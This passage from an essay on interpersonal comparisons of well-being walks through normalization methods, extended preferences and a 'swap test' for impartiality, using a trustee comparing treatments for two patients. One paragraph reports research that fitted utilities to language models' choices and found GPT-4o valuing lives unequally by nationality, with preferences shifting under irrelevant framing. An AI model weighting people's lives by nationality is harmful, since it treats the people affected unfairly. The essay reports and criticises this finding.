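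Another method rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across the options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends it as the most plausible way to give all individuals "equal say". Suppose the list has 20 treatments. Ten, including X, would cure Ann's rash, and the rest would do nothing for her. Only two would help Ben, the pill and an expensive drug that would cure him. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for Ann and about 0.25 for Ben. Dividing each gain by the person's standard deviation gives 2 for X and about 2.4 for Y, so this method favors Y.

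Ben benefits here because few treatments work for him, regardless of how much his migraines hurt. If researchers then invented eight more complete cures for migraine, none of which affected Ann, X would score about 2.1 and Y about 1.3. The ranking would flip even though neither patient's condition had changed. Equal say is an attractive ideal for a vote, where the aim is equal influence, but it seems wrong for measuring how much good a treatment does, because it gives a person with trivial complaints as much influence as one in agony.

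One could instead count the smallest improvements that a person can notice. Suppose Ann could distinguish 30 steps between her rash and a cure. Suppose also that Ben could distinguish 60 between his migraines and a cure, and that the pill would take him through 36 of them. Y then wins by 36 to 30, the same ratio as 1.2 to 1. This method assumes that only pleasure and pain matter and that every noticeable step is worth the same to everyone. A person with finer senses would count as gaining more from the same treatment.

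Harsanyi preferred to use imagination. To compare how much good a new car would do him with how much a new sailboat would do his friend, he asked how much he would benefit from the boat if he had his friend's enthusiasm and skill. Philosophers call the resulting preferences extended preferences, because they are about being a particular person in a particular situation. The trustee could ask whether she would rather be Ann and have her rash cured, or be Ben and have his migraines reduced by the pill.

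Of these methods, only this one has the trustee consider directly what each treatment would be like for the person who gets it. But it assumes that there is a right answer, or at least that sensible people would give the same one. If the trustee takes on all of Ann's tastes when she imagines being Ann, and all of Ben's when she imagines being Ben, it is unclear whose tastes she should use to compare the two. If she uses her own and she dreads headaches, she will favour Ben.

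| Method | What it treats as equal | X for Ann | Y for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The distance from each person's worst option to their best | 1 | 0.6 |
| Variance | The spread of each person's utilities over the original 20 options | 2 | 2.4 |
| Noticeable steps | Every smallest improvement that anyone can notice | 30 | 36 |
| Extended preferences | Whatever the observer would find equally good to live through | Depends on the observer | Depends on the observer |

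Health economists sometimes ask more directly how many people you would have to cure of one condition to do as much good as curing one person of another. If the trustee thinks that curing two people's rashes is as good as curing one person's migraines, Ben's unit is worth two of Ann's. This method assumes that benefits to different people add up, so it can't help to convince Taurek. But it does make the trustee's estimate explicit, so her colleagues can argue with it.

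Broome thinks that judgements of this kind partly determine what an amount of good *is*. In a passage that the philosopher Jake Nebel quotes, he says that calling one benefit weightier than another is an ethical judgement, and that such judgements help determine how we measure people's good. Nebel disagrees, and is inclined to think that there is some way to compare people's well-being that doesn't depend on such judgements. If Nebel is right, the trustee's figure of 2 could be wrong even if she had thought carefully about what should count for more. If Broome is right, she still can't choose any figure she likes, because it has to fit with her other beliefs about which outcomes are better.

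### The swap test

Once the scale is finished, the trustee can check it for favouritism by swapping people and seeing whether the scores change. *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes impartiality as indifference to which individual occupies which position. Suppose she swaps her mother with a patient in the distant ward who is in equal pain. If every patient counts for 1, the scores stay at 40 and 60. If she counts her mother as 22, they change from 61 and 60 to 40 and 81. This second scale fails the check because the scores changed when only the two patients' places did.

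She has to swap everything that matters about the two people's situations. If she swapped only the treatments, giving Ann the migraine pill and Ben the ointment, the scores would rightly change, because neither treatment would work.

Some language models fail a similar test. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the choices. From these they calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such utilities describe a model's choices and are no evidence of what the lives are worth. They may not even describe the choices very reliably. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose while doing different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The models' broad rankings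 hardly changed, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Other changes that should be irrelevant can also affect models' choices. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), asking in another language sometimes raised the payment that models accepted for a user's inconvenience up to a hundredfold. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models often weighted identical investment portfolios differently when the portfolios' labels or positions changed.

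Passing the swap test is much easier than getting the scale right. Like rewriting a reason without mentioning oneself, the test can't show that the patient numbers are wrong. It also can't settle whether a migraine unit should count double, or how to combine the numbers once the units are fixed. Suppose the trustee is comparing 5 units of well-being for each of two people with 10 for one and 0 for the other. Adding the units gives a tie, adding their square roots favours the equal outcome, and adding their squares favours the unequal one by 100 to 50. All three scales pass the test, since none of them depends on which person gets the 10.

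A scale can also favour particular people without naming them. If all the trustee's neighbours live beside a river, she could favour them by counting pain double for "patients who live within a mile of a river". Exchanging two patients' whole situations, including their addresses, would not reveal the bias, because the scores stay the same. To find it, she has to ask why living near a river should make pain worse, and whether the answer would convince someone who lives far from one.

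Exchanging the people on the list can't show that somebody is missing from it, either. If the charity's scale covers only registered patients, a man who has had migraines for years but never managed to see a doctor has no score, and exchanging registered patients won't give him one.
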